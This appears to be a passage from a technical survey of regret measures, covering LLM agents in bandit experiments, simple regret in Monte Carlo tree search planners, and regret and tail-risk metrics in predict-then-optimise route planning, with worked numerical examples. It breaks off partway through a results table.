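Cumulative reward and regret remain the usual measures, according to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026). *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, reports average reward, cumulative regret, the share of best-arm choices and the suffix failure frequency. On a fixed bandit, expected regret gives the same information as expected reward, but the suffix failure frequency adds to it.

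In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had groups of ten agents play a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds, and tested whether agents do better when they can see what the others played. One of their three models, GPT-OSS-20B, earned less reward and accumulated more regret when it could see the others' choices. They similarly caution that these two plotted results are "not independent replications", because both come from the same actions and the same true averages.

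Each condition involved up to 8,000 choices, but agents that copy one another don't provide independent evidence, so Jha and colleagues averaged over each group and treated their eight environment seeds as the sample. With equal compute, GPT-OSS earned 1.24 less per round when it had access to its peers, with a standard error of 0.45. The 95% interval for this difference is −2.30 to −0.18, but correcting for the three models tested widens it to about −2.65 to 0.17, which includes zero. Eight seeds were enough to detect a larger effect. A version of UCB designed to learn from peers earned 25.7 more over the 100 rounds than ordinary UCB, with an interval from 18.9 to 32.5.

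In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) compared numerical algorithms with methods based on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They used only five seeds for their simulated film recommendations. One of their own methods asks the model several times to predict the reward of every option and treats disagreement among the replies as uncertainty. On a task where a language model set the rewards, this method had a mean regret of 35.6, against 36.0 for asking the model directly which option to choose. Both had a standard deviation of 6.9.

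Berdica and colleagues present a regret of 35.6 as the best result. With five seeds per method, the 95% interval for its advantage of 0.4 runs from −9.7 to 10.5. It would take about 4,700 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4. LinUCB, a numerical algorithm that fits a linear model to each option, had a regret of 43.2, which isn't clearly worse than 35.6 either. Five seeds were enough to show a difference on a task with rewards based on features of the text. The new method's regret there was 2.6 and the runner-up's was 8.2, with an interval for the difference of roughly 2.9 to 8.3.

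Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, also found large effects in a small sample. They ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B ten times per condition, changing only the names of three arms. In the simplest version, the arms always paid 75, 50 and 25. They divided regret by the largest possible regret, so 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15. On a clothing recommendation task, OLMo scored 0.00 when the arms' names ranked them correctly from highest to lowest, and 1.00 when the names of the best and worst arms were swapped.

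Gemini was steadier and matched UCB in most conditions. On the clothing task, however, it scored 0.07 when names that drew on real-world knowledge were helpful and 0.56 when they were misleading. Because scores must lie between 0 and 1, one can bound the uncertainty without the individual results. Ten scores averaging 0.56 have a standard error of at most 0.17, which gives a rough interval of 0.19 to 0.93 at the widest, still above UCB's 0.15. This bound is too loose to confirm that 0.07 is better than 0.15. Austin and colleagues call the small number of runs a major limitation.

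They also subtracted 100 from every payoff, which made the payoffs −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change the regret of any given sequence of choices, but the models generally explored much more when payoffs were negative. Regret measured with positive payoffs may therefore not be the same when the problem is expressed as losses.

Some recent agents still lock in to one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, the language-model agents tended to choose the better peer either nearly every time or almost never, while UCB chose it most of the time. Averaging the language-model runs would give a level of performance that few of them had.

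### Regret of the final choice

A laboratory looking for one good candidate needs to measure simple regret instead. Karim and Keon (2026) did this in *Explore or Confirm?*, using a simulated search for a good protein and newer models that included GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent could make 60 noisy measurements among 160,000 candidates, most of which didn't work at all, and then nominated one. Each measurement could test a new candidate or re-test an old one.

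Karim and Keon split simple regret into two parts:

simple regret = (best available − best measured) + (best measured − nominated).

They call the first part exploration loss and the second selection loss. They ran the agents on an artificial landscape and on real data for two proteins, including one called GB1, with the best candidate worth 8.762 on each. Subtracting each agent's average final pick from 8.762 gives its simple regret:

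| Agent | Share of measurements spent re-testing, artificial landscape | Simple regret, artificial landscape | Simple regret, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.14 | 3.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.06 | 7.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 1.00 | 7.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 1.09 | 2.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 1.07 | 3.86 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 0.89 | 2.67 |

The five models look almost equally good on the artificial landscape, but they fell short for different reasons. Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek spent most of their measurements re-testing candidates. They chose well among the few they had tried, and nearly all of their loss came from exploring too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule but had a selection loss of 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the rule. In 78% of its runs on this landscape, it nominated a candidate it had measured only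 once.

DeepSeek has the lowest regret of the five models on the artificial landscape and the highest on GB1. Every search on the artificial landscape began from a known candidate with a value of 6.87, which is 78% of the maximum, so an agent could score fairly well with little exploration. On GB1, DeepSeek tried an average of 2.4 different candidates per search and ended with a value of 0.84.

The scripted rule beat every model on the artificial landscape, but Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which setting worked best on each landscape. The models had no such tuning. Karim and Keon regard GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the rule on GB1 as uncertain.

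Splitting the loss also helps in choosing a remedy. A summary of past measurements, similar to the one that helped GPT-4 in 2024, changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points in the three models that re-tested most. A list of promising untried candidates reduced their re-testing sharply, and on GB1 it improved the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek by more than three points each. Karim and Keon also replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches on the artificial landscape, using the last round to re-test the model's top three candidates. This recovered about 23% of its selection loss.

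## Tree-search planners and the regret of the chosen action

Monte Carlo tree search is a family of methods that let a program, such as one that plays Go or plots a boat's course, try thousands of moves in a simulator before making a real one. The planner simulates many possible futures from its current state, stores the results in a tree, and uses them to choose one action. It then carries out that action and repeats the process from the state it reaches. As in the protein search, only the final choice has consequences, so simple regret is the natural measure.

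In planning, the value of an action also depends on what happens afterwards. V\*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under optimal play, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in s and playing optimally from then on. The simple regret of choosing a is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which measures only the loss from this choice.

### How UCT searches

The best-known method is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, describe its steps. For each simulated future, or rollout, UCT does the following:

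1. Start at the current state, which is the root of the tree. In each state s, try any untested action first. Otherwise pick the action with the highest value of Q̂(s, a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s, a)), the same kind of upper confidence bound that bandit algorithms use. Q̂ is the average total reward that has followed the action so far, n counts visits, and c sets the strength of exploration.
2. When the rollout leaves the tree, add the first new state to the tree and simulate the rest of the episode.
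3. For each action taken inside the tree, update its count and its average with the reward that followed it.

When time runs out, the planner picks an action at the root. Feldman and Domshlak point out that UCT never had a proper rule for this step. Some programs pick the action with the highest average, and others pick the one with the most visits.

The planner therefore runs a separate bandit algorithm at each state in the tree to keep the cumulative regret of its rollouts low. But the losses in these rollouts are only simulated. Bubeck and colleagues, thinking of the Go program MoGo, noted that simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one. This observation led them to define simple regret.

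### An uneven split and an even one

Suppose two actions lead to a win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and a planner has 1,000 rollouts to divide between them. An algorithm built for low cumulative regret would usually give most of them to the better action, say 900, and the other 100 to the worse one. Another algorithm could give each action 500. Either way, the planner then recommends the action with the higher observed win rate.

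| | 900 and 100 | 500 and 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cumulative regret | 10 | 50 |
| Standard error of the difference in win rates | 0.053 | 0.031 |
| Chance of recommending the worse action | 2.9% | 0.07% |
| Expected simple regret | 0.0029 | 0.00007 |

The even split has five times the simulated regret of the uneven split but about a fortieth of the simple regret. The uneven split gives the worse action only 100 rollouts, and the estimate of that action's win rate accounts for 90% of the variance in the comparison.

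If the rollouts were patients in a trial, the even split would cure 40 fewer of them. It would then raise the cure rate among later patients by about 0.28 percentage points, so it would cure more people overall only if doctors went on to treat more than about 14,000 people. In a simulator the 40 lost wins don't matter, so the even split is better from the first real move.

Simple regret also depends on the recommendation rule. If the planner drew its final action at random, in proportion to the rollouts each action received, its simple regret would equal its cumulative regret divided by 1,000. It would then be lower for the uneven split (0.01) than for the even one (0.05).

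### How far the theorem reaches

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the conflict is general. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi summarize the result as a lower bound in which simple regret is at least exp(−C × pseudo-regret) for some positive constant C.

The proof considers the case where the best arm and the worst arm have both returned only zeros. The data don't distinguish them, so for some ordering of the arms any rule misses the best one at least half the time. The chance of such a streak shrinks exponentially with the number of times these two arms are pulled. But an algorithm with low cumulative regret soon switches to a third arm and pulls these two only about log n times, so the chance of a streak shrinks only as a power of n. The theorem needs the third arm because, with only two, one of them would receive at least half the pulls, and the chance of a streak would shrink exponentially in n.

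The theorem describes what happens when n is large, and a planner may stop before n is large enough. In Bubeck and colleagues' own simulations, uniform sampling had not overtaken UCB at the largest n they plotted. They explain that by the time it does, the simple regret of both is usually tiny, sometimes below computer precision.

More recently, *Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found similar results. It compared methods for finding the best arm on four benchmarks with budgets of 150 to 1,200 pulls, running each 20,000 times. Sampling the arms evenly led to the wrong choice in 29% to 39% of runs, more often than any other method. A UCB variant at its least exploratory setting was wrong in 13% to 22%. With many arms, sampling evenly wastes most of the pulls on arms that are clearly bad.

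Their own method, VarDE, pulls the arm that should most reduce the uncertainty of the final decision, given how noisy each arm is and how close it is to being the best. It had the lowest error on every benchmark, but only when the best of its three settings was picked for each one. On one benchmark its lead was 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.3. VarDE also isn't always close to the best split. For the two actions in the table, its formula at a sharp setting (a temperature of 0.05) gives a long-run split of about 880 to 120, nearly the same as the uneven column.

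### Planners built for simple regret

Sampling evenly has a further problem in a tree, because a state's value is that of its best continuation, while random continuations give an average. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, built test trees around pairs of options whose values sum to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Random sampling values every such pair at 0.5, even if one option is excellent.

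UCT can fail for the opposite reason, by settling on an action too early. In one test problem, a planner moves along a chain of ten states and can stop or go on at each. Stopping earns a reward of 0.9 in the first state, 0.8 in the second, and so on down to 0, while going on at all ten earns 1. When Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on this problem in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, it recommended stopping in the first state.

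Until a rollout reaches the end, going on looks worse than stopping. In n visits to a state, UCT tries an action that looks worse only about log n times, so after n rollouts the second state has had about log n visits, the third about log log n, and so on. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) proved that in a tree of depth D, UCT's regret can be as large as D − 1 nested exponentials. Three nested exponentials, exp(exp(exp(1))), come to about 3.8 million, and four come to a number with more than 1.6 million digits. Yet the simple regret of stopping at once is only 0.1, so a planner that does so would get 90% of the optimum if scored by value, but zero if scored by how often it finds the best action.

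Tolpin and Shimony's remedy changes only the root, where the planner chooses its real action, and keeps UCT everywhere else. One rule gives half the rollouts to the action that currently looks best and shares the rest among the others. This beats an even split when there are many actions, because the leading action's estimate enters every comparison. Another rule replaces log n in the UCB bonus with √n, so neglected actions get more visits. For a plain bandit, they proved that simple regret eventually falls exponentially in n under the first rule and exponentially in √n under the second. On a sailing problem where a boat crosses a 6 × 6 grid in shifting wind, both schemes generally beat UCT and depended much less on the choice of c.

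Feldman and Domshlak changed how actions are selected throughout the tree. They argue that sampling below the root serves two purposes, finding the best action and estimating its value, and that UCT makes every rollout serve both. Their planner, BRUE, divides each rollout at a switching depth, which moves up one level with every rollout and then starts again from the bottom. BRUE picks actions at random above that depth and follows the actions that currently look best below it. It updates only the value of the last random action, so the estimate comes from good continuations instead of random ones.

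BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially in the number of rollouts, whereas the guarantee for UCT is only polynomial. But the constants in BRUE's bound are enormous. For a problem with two decisions, two actions at each, outcome probabilities of at least 0.5, and a gap of 0.1 between the actions at the last step, the published formula gives no useful bound until about 26 million rollouts.

In practice BRUE helped much sooner. Feldman and Domshlak ran it from 1,000 random starting states on sailing grids from 5 × 5 to 40 × 40 and measured the average simple regret of the chosen action. UCT barely improved with more planning time, even on the smallest grid. Tolpin and Shimony's first scheme did much better on that grid, and BRUE did better still, except when planning time was short. A version of BRUE that discards the oldest tenth of its samples, collected when choices in the tree were still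 poor, did better than the original.

### Boltzmann search

Painter and colleagues designed a planner, BTS, that usually picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q̂/α) and occasionally picks one at random. The temperature α sets how strongly it favours actions with high estimated value Q̂. BTS values each state by its best action instead of by the average of past rollouts. Painter and colleagues proved that its simple regret falls exponentially at any temperature.

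An earlier Boltzmann planner, MENTS, lacks this guarantee because it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. If the final reward in the ten-state chain is 0.5 instead of 1, stopping at once is optimal. But at a temperature of 1, MENTS's value estimates converge to 2.74 for going on and 0.9 for stopping, so more rollouts make it more likely to recommend the wrong action. Painter and colleagues' second planner, DENTS, also uses a randomness bonus, but only to guide the search, not to make the final recommendation.

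Each planner ran 25 times on two grid problems. On Frozen Lake, where the only reward comes at the goal, BTS improved more over time than UCT, and DENTS did about as well as MENTS. On a 6 × 6 sailing problem, UCT performed well, and the new planners did about as well but no better.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the two studies from 2012. Painter and colleagues tuned each planner's parameters and measured the average return of its whole recommended policy. Feldman and Domshlak set c by a fixed rule and measured the regret of the first action. Tolpin and Shimony found UCT very sensitive to c, so tuning alone could explain the disagreement, but so could the different measures.

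Painter and colleagues also tested their planners on Go. Nobody can calculate the regret of a move on a full board, so they measured win rate instead. DENTS won 58 of 100 games against PUCT, the type of search AlphaGo Zero used. The 95% interval for its win rate is 48% to 68%, so the two planners could be equally strong. Each had five seconds per move, in which DENTS completed about 4,700 rollouts and PUCT about 1,050. Any real advantage may therefore come from faster sampling as much as from better exploration.

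### From single decisions to whole episodes

Simple regret concerns one decision, but a planner makes a new one at every step. An identity connects the two scales. If a policy π visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, then

V\*(s₀) − J(π) = E[ Σ ( V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The left side is the policy's regret over the episode, and the right side is the expected sum of its per-step losses. The proof takes four steps:

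1. By definition, Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁), the next reward plus the optimal value of the next state.
2. The expected loss at step t is therefore the expected value of V\*(sₜ) − rₜ − V\*(sₜ₊₁).
3. When one adds up the steps, V\*(s₁) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The same happens for every later state until the end.
4. What remains is V\*(s₀) minus the expected total reward, because the value after the last step is zero.

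Feldman and Domshlak use this argument in their analysis of BRUE. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a more general version that compares any two policies and discounts future rewards. It credits this version to Kakade and Langford (2002).

On the altered chain, for example, MENTS goes on at every state and ends with 0.5. The optimum is 0.9, so its regret is 0.4. Going on loses 0.1 in each of the first four states, because the best available payoff drops from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and then 0.5. After that it loses nothing, since the final reward is also 0.5. The per-step losses show that all the regret comes from the first four decisions, while the episode's value shows only the total.

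Per-step losses are also far less noisy than returns. The planner above picks an action with win probability 0.5 over one with 0.6 in 3% of its decisions, so its mean regret is 0.003. Estimating that regret from win-or-lose outcomes with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 240,000 real decisions. If the evaluator knows both win probabilities and records a loss of 0 or 0.1 for each decision, about 290 decisions are enough.

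The losses must come from states that the policy itself reaches. A chess program might play perfectly in positions from grandmaster games but badly in the positions its own mistakes lead to. Its average loss on the grandmaster positions would be zero, but its regret in real games could be large.

The evaluator also needs V\* and Q\*, which usually requires solving the problem exactly. An approximate value function V̂ still gives the right ranking if the evaluator computes each loss as V̂(sₜ) minus the expected value of rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁). By the same cancellation, the losses then add up to V̂(s₀) − J(π), so every policy's total is off by the same constant. But the individual losses can be wrong, or even negative, which can lead the evaluator to blame the wrong decision.

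Estimation errors do more harm when a planner acts on them. If every estimate of Q\* is within ε of its true value, a planner may overrate its chosen action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so it can lose up to 2ε at a step. With a discount factor γ, the identity bounds the total loss by 2ε/(1 − γ), a standard result that Luong and colleagues also use. At γ = 0.99, the total can reach 200ε.

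### Optimality gaps in recent evaluations

Luong and colleagues use different measures for different problems. On sailing and two other grid problems, they plot the average return of what each planner recommends, over 100 runs and with 95% intervals. VarDE had the highest returns on sailing and Frozen Lake, but the returns alone don't show how close it came to optimal. On artificial trees, they report the error in the estimated value of the root. This differs from regret, because a planner that overrates every action by 5 has a large error but still chooses the best action. They compute V\* and the final policy's value exactly only on small river-swimming problems, where they report the policy's largest shortfall in any state as a fraction of the largest optimal value.

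Ouerdane and colleagues study control problems with known optima and report both a gap and a regret. Their gap adds the optimal cost from the last state reached to the cost accumulated so far, so that cutting an episode short doesn't distort it. By the identity above, the gap's numerator is the sum of the discounted per-step losses. Their regret compares the immediate cost of the policy's action with that of the optimal action in the same state, and ignores what follows. If the cost is distance from a target plus fuel, a controller that never burns fuel has negative regret at every step where the optimal controller would burn some, even though it never reaches the target. They describe this regret as a diagnostic to accompany the gap, and ranking policies by it alone would be misleading.

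*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro with LAMA-2011, a classical planner that gives up some plan quality for speed, on block-stacking puzzles. It reports a success rate and a gap, which is the number of extra steps divided by the optimal number of steps. The optimal number comes from a formula because a search method that guarantees optimal plans finished no puzzles within its 60-second limit.

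That gap covers only valid plans, so it can favour a planner that fails often. Suppose one planner solves ten puzzles, five easy ones optimally and five hard ones with 20% more steps than necessary. Its mean gap is 10%, while a planner that solves only the five easy puzzles, also optimally, has a gap of zero. The problem is visible in the success rates, which are 100% and 50%, and comparing the gaps only on the five puzzles that both planners solved would remove it.

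A planner that optimises its own objective exactly can have higher regret than a greedy planner if the evaluator uses a different objective. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) tests planners that decide the order in which to teach skills with prerequisites. When the planners and the evaluator shared an objective, the exact planner had zero normalised regret and the greedy one had 0.0000006. The study then gave both planners an objective based on a different model of how students learn, but kept the evaluator the same. Under the new model, the exact planner found the best plan for all ten teaching targets and beat the greedy planner on eight of them. Under the evaluator's objective, its mean regret was 0.00025, compared with 0.00020 for the greedy planner. The greedy planner also did better when both used a second student model, with a regret of 0.00005 compared with 0.00018. All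 of these regrets are tiny, so the choice of planner hardly matters here, which a ranking alone would not show.

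## Route planning from predicted costs

The tree-search planners could simulate what would follow each action. A delivery company that plans tomorrow's routes this evening doesn't yet know the travel times. It can only predict them, plan from the predictions and find out the next day how good the plan was. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, call this a predict-then-optimise problem. For one trip it works like this:

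1. A model predicts the travel time of each road from features such as the weather and the time of day.
2. A solver finds the route that would be fastest if the predictions were right.
3. Once the true times are known, the evaluator runs the solver on them to find the route that really was fastest.

The model and the solver together form the policy. The third step gives an exact comparator for every instance, which nobody has for a game of Go.

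### Scoring a route afterwards

Write c for the true travel times of all the roads, ĉ for the predicted times, and w(c) for the route that is fastest under the times c. The total time of a route, written c·w, is the sum of the times of its roads. The regret on one instance is then

regret = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c).

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, note that the second term doesn't depend on the predictions, so minimising expected regret also minimises expected cost.

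Prediction error is a poor substitute for regret or objective value. Suppose three routes take 20, 22 and 45 minutes. A model that predicts 23, 22 and 45 is wrong by 3 minutes on one route, picks the 22-minute route and has a regret of 2 minutes. A model that predicts 40, 44 and 90 doubles every time but has zero regret, because it still picks the fastest route. Doubling the true times instead of the predictions doubles the regret of any given choice, so slow days and long trips weigh more in the mean regret.

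To put problems of different sizes on one scale, Tang and Khalil (2023), in *CaVE*, divide total regret by total optimal cost:

normalised regret = Σ regret / Σ c·w(c).

A value of 0.07 means that the chosen routes took 7% longer in total than the best routes in hindsight. If the best routes average 40 minutes, the chosen ones take an average of 2.8 minutes longer. A few trips may account for most of the excess. If the best routes all take the same time, nine out of ten trips could have been optimal and the tenth 70% too long. Some papers instead calculate the percentage for each trip and then average them, which can change how policies rank.

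### Regret that no planner can avoid

A regret of 0.07 also doesn't mean a better model could save 7%, because the comparator in the formula uses the true times, which no planner has when it chooses. Suppose route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 20 or 60 with equal chance, and nothing predicts which. B averages 40 minutes, so the best policy always takes A. On half the days B would have been 10 minutes faster, so this policy has a mean regret of 5 minutes. The best routes in hindsight average 25 minutes, giving a normalised regret of 5/25 = 0.20.

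| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time | 30 | 40 |
| Mean regret against the best route in hindsight | 5 | 15 |
| Mean regret against the best policy without hindsight | 0 | 10 |

The choice of comparator moves both regrets by 5 minutes and leaves the gap between the policies at 10.

For a choice between two actions, this floor is positive exactly when each action has some chance of being strictly better than the other, given what the planner can observe. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves this condition. Unpredictable travel times alone are not enough. If B took 20 or 28 minutes, it would still be the faster route every day, so the floor would be zero.

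Better features can reduce the minimum achievable regret. Suppose a forecast of B's traffic is right 80% of the time. After a forecast of light traffic, B averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, so the best policy takes B on those days and A on the others. Its mean time falls to 29 minutes and its regret to 4 minutes. A forecast that is right between 50% and 75% of the time doesn't help here, because B would still average at least 30 minutes after a forecast of light traffic.

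*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) splits a model's mean regret into this floor and the excess above it. The excess is the average extra time that the model's routes take compared with the best policy's routes. The best policy needs only the average travel time of each road given the features, because a route's expected time is the sum of its roads' expected times. With the 80% forecast, a model that reduces its regret from 4.5 to 4 minutes has improved by only 11%, but it has removed all the avoidable regret.

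For a planner with no features, Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Covariance*, equates the floor with what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. In the example without a forecast, an always-accurate traffic report would save the driver an average of 5 minutes per trip. Aldridge also proves an upper limit on this value that can be computed without solving any routing problem. For a choice of one route from a list, the limit is the square root of the summed variances of the routes' travel times. This is 20 minutes in the example, so the limit can be loose.

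Aldridge proposes the no-feature regret as a baseline that a trained model should beat. With the 80% forecast, a useful model must have a regret between 4 and 5 minutes. If a model's regret is above 5 minutes, ignoring the forecast and always taking A would be better.

### What a routing benchmark measures

Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, compared training methods on tours that visit every location once and return to the start. A linear model predicted the cost of each leg from ten features. Some results for 200 locations follow, with regret as a percentage of each instance's optimal cost:

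| Training method | Mean regret | 95th percentile | Worst of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (accurate predictions only) | 97.8% | 162.2% | 298.5% |
| CaVE | 13.9% | 18.8% | 31.4% |
| PFYL | 13.0% | 19.2% | 54.0% |
| DFLNOL, fast neural route-finder | 14.0% | 21.7% | 58.1% |
| DFLNOL, standard solver | 10.1% | 16.7% | 50.4% |

Least squares trains the model to predict costs accurately, without considering the resulting routes. Its tours cost almost twice the optimum. The other methods are forms of decision-focused learning, which trains the model to make predictions that lead to good routes. DFLNOL is Zheng and colleagues' own method. Its two rows use the same predictions, so the fast route-finder adds about 3.9 points of regret, but it takes 14 milliseconds per tour instead of about two seconds.

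Some of the remaining 10.1% is unavoidable. The program that generated the data multiplied part of each leg's cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which no feature predicts. Anyone with such a program can estimate the floor directly:

1. For each test instance, set the random factors to their average, which is 1.
2. Solve for the best tour under those costs.
3. Score that tour under the true costs and average its regret over the instances.

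DFLNOL with the standard solver has the lowest mean and 95th percentile in the table, but CaVE has the lowest worst case. The worst case depends on one instance in 500, so it is much less reliable than the mean. All 500 instances also share one set of locations, so they are more like 500 days in one city than 500 different cities. Each method was trained only once, so these results don't show how much the scores would change with a second training run. However, DFLNOL with the standard solver had a lower mean regret than PFYL in all six combinations of tour size and cost formula. If the two methods were equally good and the settings independent, one of them would win all six only about 3% of the time.

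Wrong predictions can also make a plan impossible to carry out. A sightseer with two hours might plan five stops and find that the roads are too slow to reach them all. Zheng and colleagues handle this by fixing a correction rule in advance and measuring regret after the correction. The regret then depends on the rule as well as the predictions, so dropping the last stop gives a different regret from dropping the least interesting one.

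### Planning with hindsight values

Hindsight in the comparator doesn't affect a ranking by mean regret, but it can lead a planner to choose worse actions if the planner relies on that comparator. Suppose a driver can stay on a main road that takes 30 minutes or turn off towards a fork. One branch of the fork takes 20 minutes and the other 60, and the driver can't tell which is which. The better branch always takes 20 minutes, so a planner that averages the best outcomes in hindsight will send the driver to the fork. The driver then has to guess which branch to take, and the trip takes 40 minutes on average.

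*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) gives a similar example in which a hindsight planner accepts or rejects items one at a time. Accepting the first item is worth 0.5 on average. The planner rejects it because it values the next two items as if it could always pick the better one, and it ends up with an average of 0.45. If the problem repeats, the planner's cumulative regret grows by an average of 0.05 each time.

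### Comparators that know only the probabilities

A comparator can also have the true probabilities but not the individual outcomes. This comparator is the usual choice in bandit problems, and it produces the last row of the table for routes A and B, where the best policy has zero regret.

Even then, there is more than one way to count what the policy earned. Hssaine, Hu and Pike-Burke (2025), in *On the Limited Cost of Consistency in Points-Based Rewards Programs*, study "buy N, get one free" schemes, in which the seller has to learn the best threshold N from customers' purchases. Their comparator is the highest long-run revenue available to a seller who knows how likely customers are to buy at each point balance. They define two kinds of regret against it:

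- Counterfactual regret credits the seller, in each period, with the long-run average revenue that the current threshold would earn if it stayed in place forever.
- Observable regret credits the seller with the revenue expected in that period, given the points that customers actually hold.

Suppose a café's customer comes in with probability 0.5 on days when the next coffee is free or when one more purchase will earn a free one. On all other days the probability is 0.2. The best scheme is "buy one, get one free". In the long run the customer has a free coffee waiting on half the days, so the café sells 0.25 coffees a day, compared with 0.2 without a scheme. Over ten days the comparator's total is 2.5 sales.

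A café that knows all this and uses the best scheme from the start has zero counterfactual regret. But a new customer has no free coffee to claim on the first day, so expected sales are 0.5 that day and 0.25 on each of the other nine. The total is 2.75, which makes the observable regret −0.25. In other cases, such start-up effects can give a fully informed seller positive observable regret.

The café could also raise the threshold by one after every purchase, so the customer is always one coffee short of the reward. It would then sell 5 coffees in ten days, twice the comparator's total, and its observable regret would be −2.5. Its counterfactual regret would be positive, because the higher thresholds earn less in the long run. With "Buy two, get one free", for instance, the café sells only 0.22 coffees a day.

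Hssaine and colleagues prefer counterfactual regret because observable regret combines the cost of not knowing the customers with start-up effects, which they call mixing loss. That is a good reason to use counterfactual regret for judging whether an algorithm learned the right threshold. But a café running a ten-day promotion earns income from the extra quarter of a sale, and observable regret includes it.

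### Tail travel time and tail regret

Averages can hide rare bad trips, so some evaluators report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, show that the worst tenth of travel times and the worst tenth of regrets can favour different routes. In their example, route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B′ takes 40 minutes on nine trips in ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open.

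| Minutes | Route A | Route B′ | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time | 30 | 36.5 | A |
| Mean regret | 2.5 | 9 | A |
| CVaR of travel time, worst 10% | 30 | 40 | A |
| CVaR of regret, worst 10% | 25 | 10 | B′ |

The best routes in hindsight average 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 minutes, and A's mean travel time and mean regret are both 6.5 minutes lower than those of B′. The tails of travel time and regret rank the routes differently because subtracting the optimum changes which trips are the worst, as it can with worst-case scores. B′ is slowest when the tunnel is closed, while A has its largest regret when the tunnel is open, because the driver could have arrived 25 minutes sooner.

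The result also depends on the size of the tail. Over the worst 20% of trips, A's CVaR of regret is 12.5 minutes, since half of those trips have a regret of 25 minutes and the rest have none. B′ stays at 10 minutes. The two routes are equal over the worst 25% of trips, and A has the lower CVaR for any larger fraction.

Tail travel time is the better measure when the harm depends on how long the trip takes. Low regret doesn't help an ambulance patient who arrives late. If the patient must reach hospital within 35 minutes, A always arrives in time and B′ is late nine times in ten. Mandi and colleagues use emergency vehicles to motivate tail regret, but the danger they describe is an extreme delay, which tail travel time measures more directly.

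The portfolio example makes a stronger case for tail regret. An investor who cares only about the worst returns may avoid risky assets altogether and miss large gains when markets rise. Tail regret counts those missed gains. It also suits a manager who is judged against what was achievable, and an engineer looking for a planner's mistakes. A planner can choose well and still have a very long travel time in a snowstorm, because every route is slow. Across a mixed set of trips, the worst travel times may come mostly from the longest journeys.

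A large regret doesn't always come from a mistake, either. If nothing predicts when the tunnel will open, A's regret of 25 minutes is bad luck. Choosing B′ to avoid it makes nine out of every ten trips longer by 10 minutes.

### Training for a lower tail

In real data, each combination of features usually comes with only one set of travel times, so an evaluator can't measure the tail of regret for a particular kind of day and has to pool all the instances. Mandi and colleagues prove that the pooled CVaR is at least as high as the average of the separate CVaRs. If regret is always 0 on half the days and always 10 on the other half, mean regret is 5 whether or not the days are pooled. The separate CVaRs also average 5, but the pooled CVaR over the worst tenth of days is 10.

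The training method RESTRO builds on SPO+, a standard method that minimises an upper bound on regret instead of regret itself. RESTRO gives more weight to the training instances with the largest losses. The experiments tested it on shortest paths across a 5 × 5 grid, on portfolios of 50 assets, and on knapsack problems, where the solver picks the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each experiment used 800 training, 200 validation and 1,000 test instances, with new training and test data for each of five seeds.

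On ordinary data, choices that are good on average also tend to have small tails. Mandi and colleagues therefore made a second version with erratic costs. In the routing problem, some roads took a tenth of their usual time in 80% of cases and three times their usual time in the other 20%. These roads were 32% faster on average but occasionally very slow. The table gives the CVaR of regret over the worst 10% of test instances, as the mean and standard deviation across seeds:

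| Problem | Least squares | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, ordinary | 0.53 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.06 |
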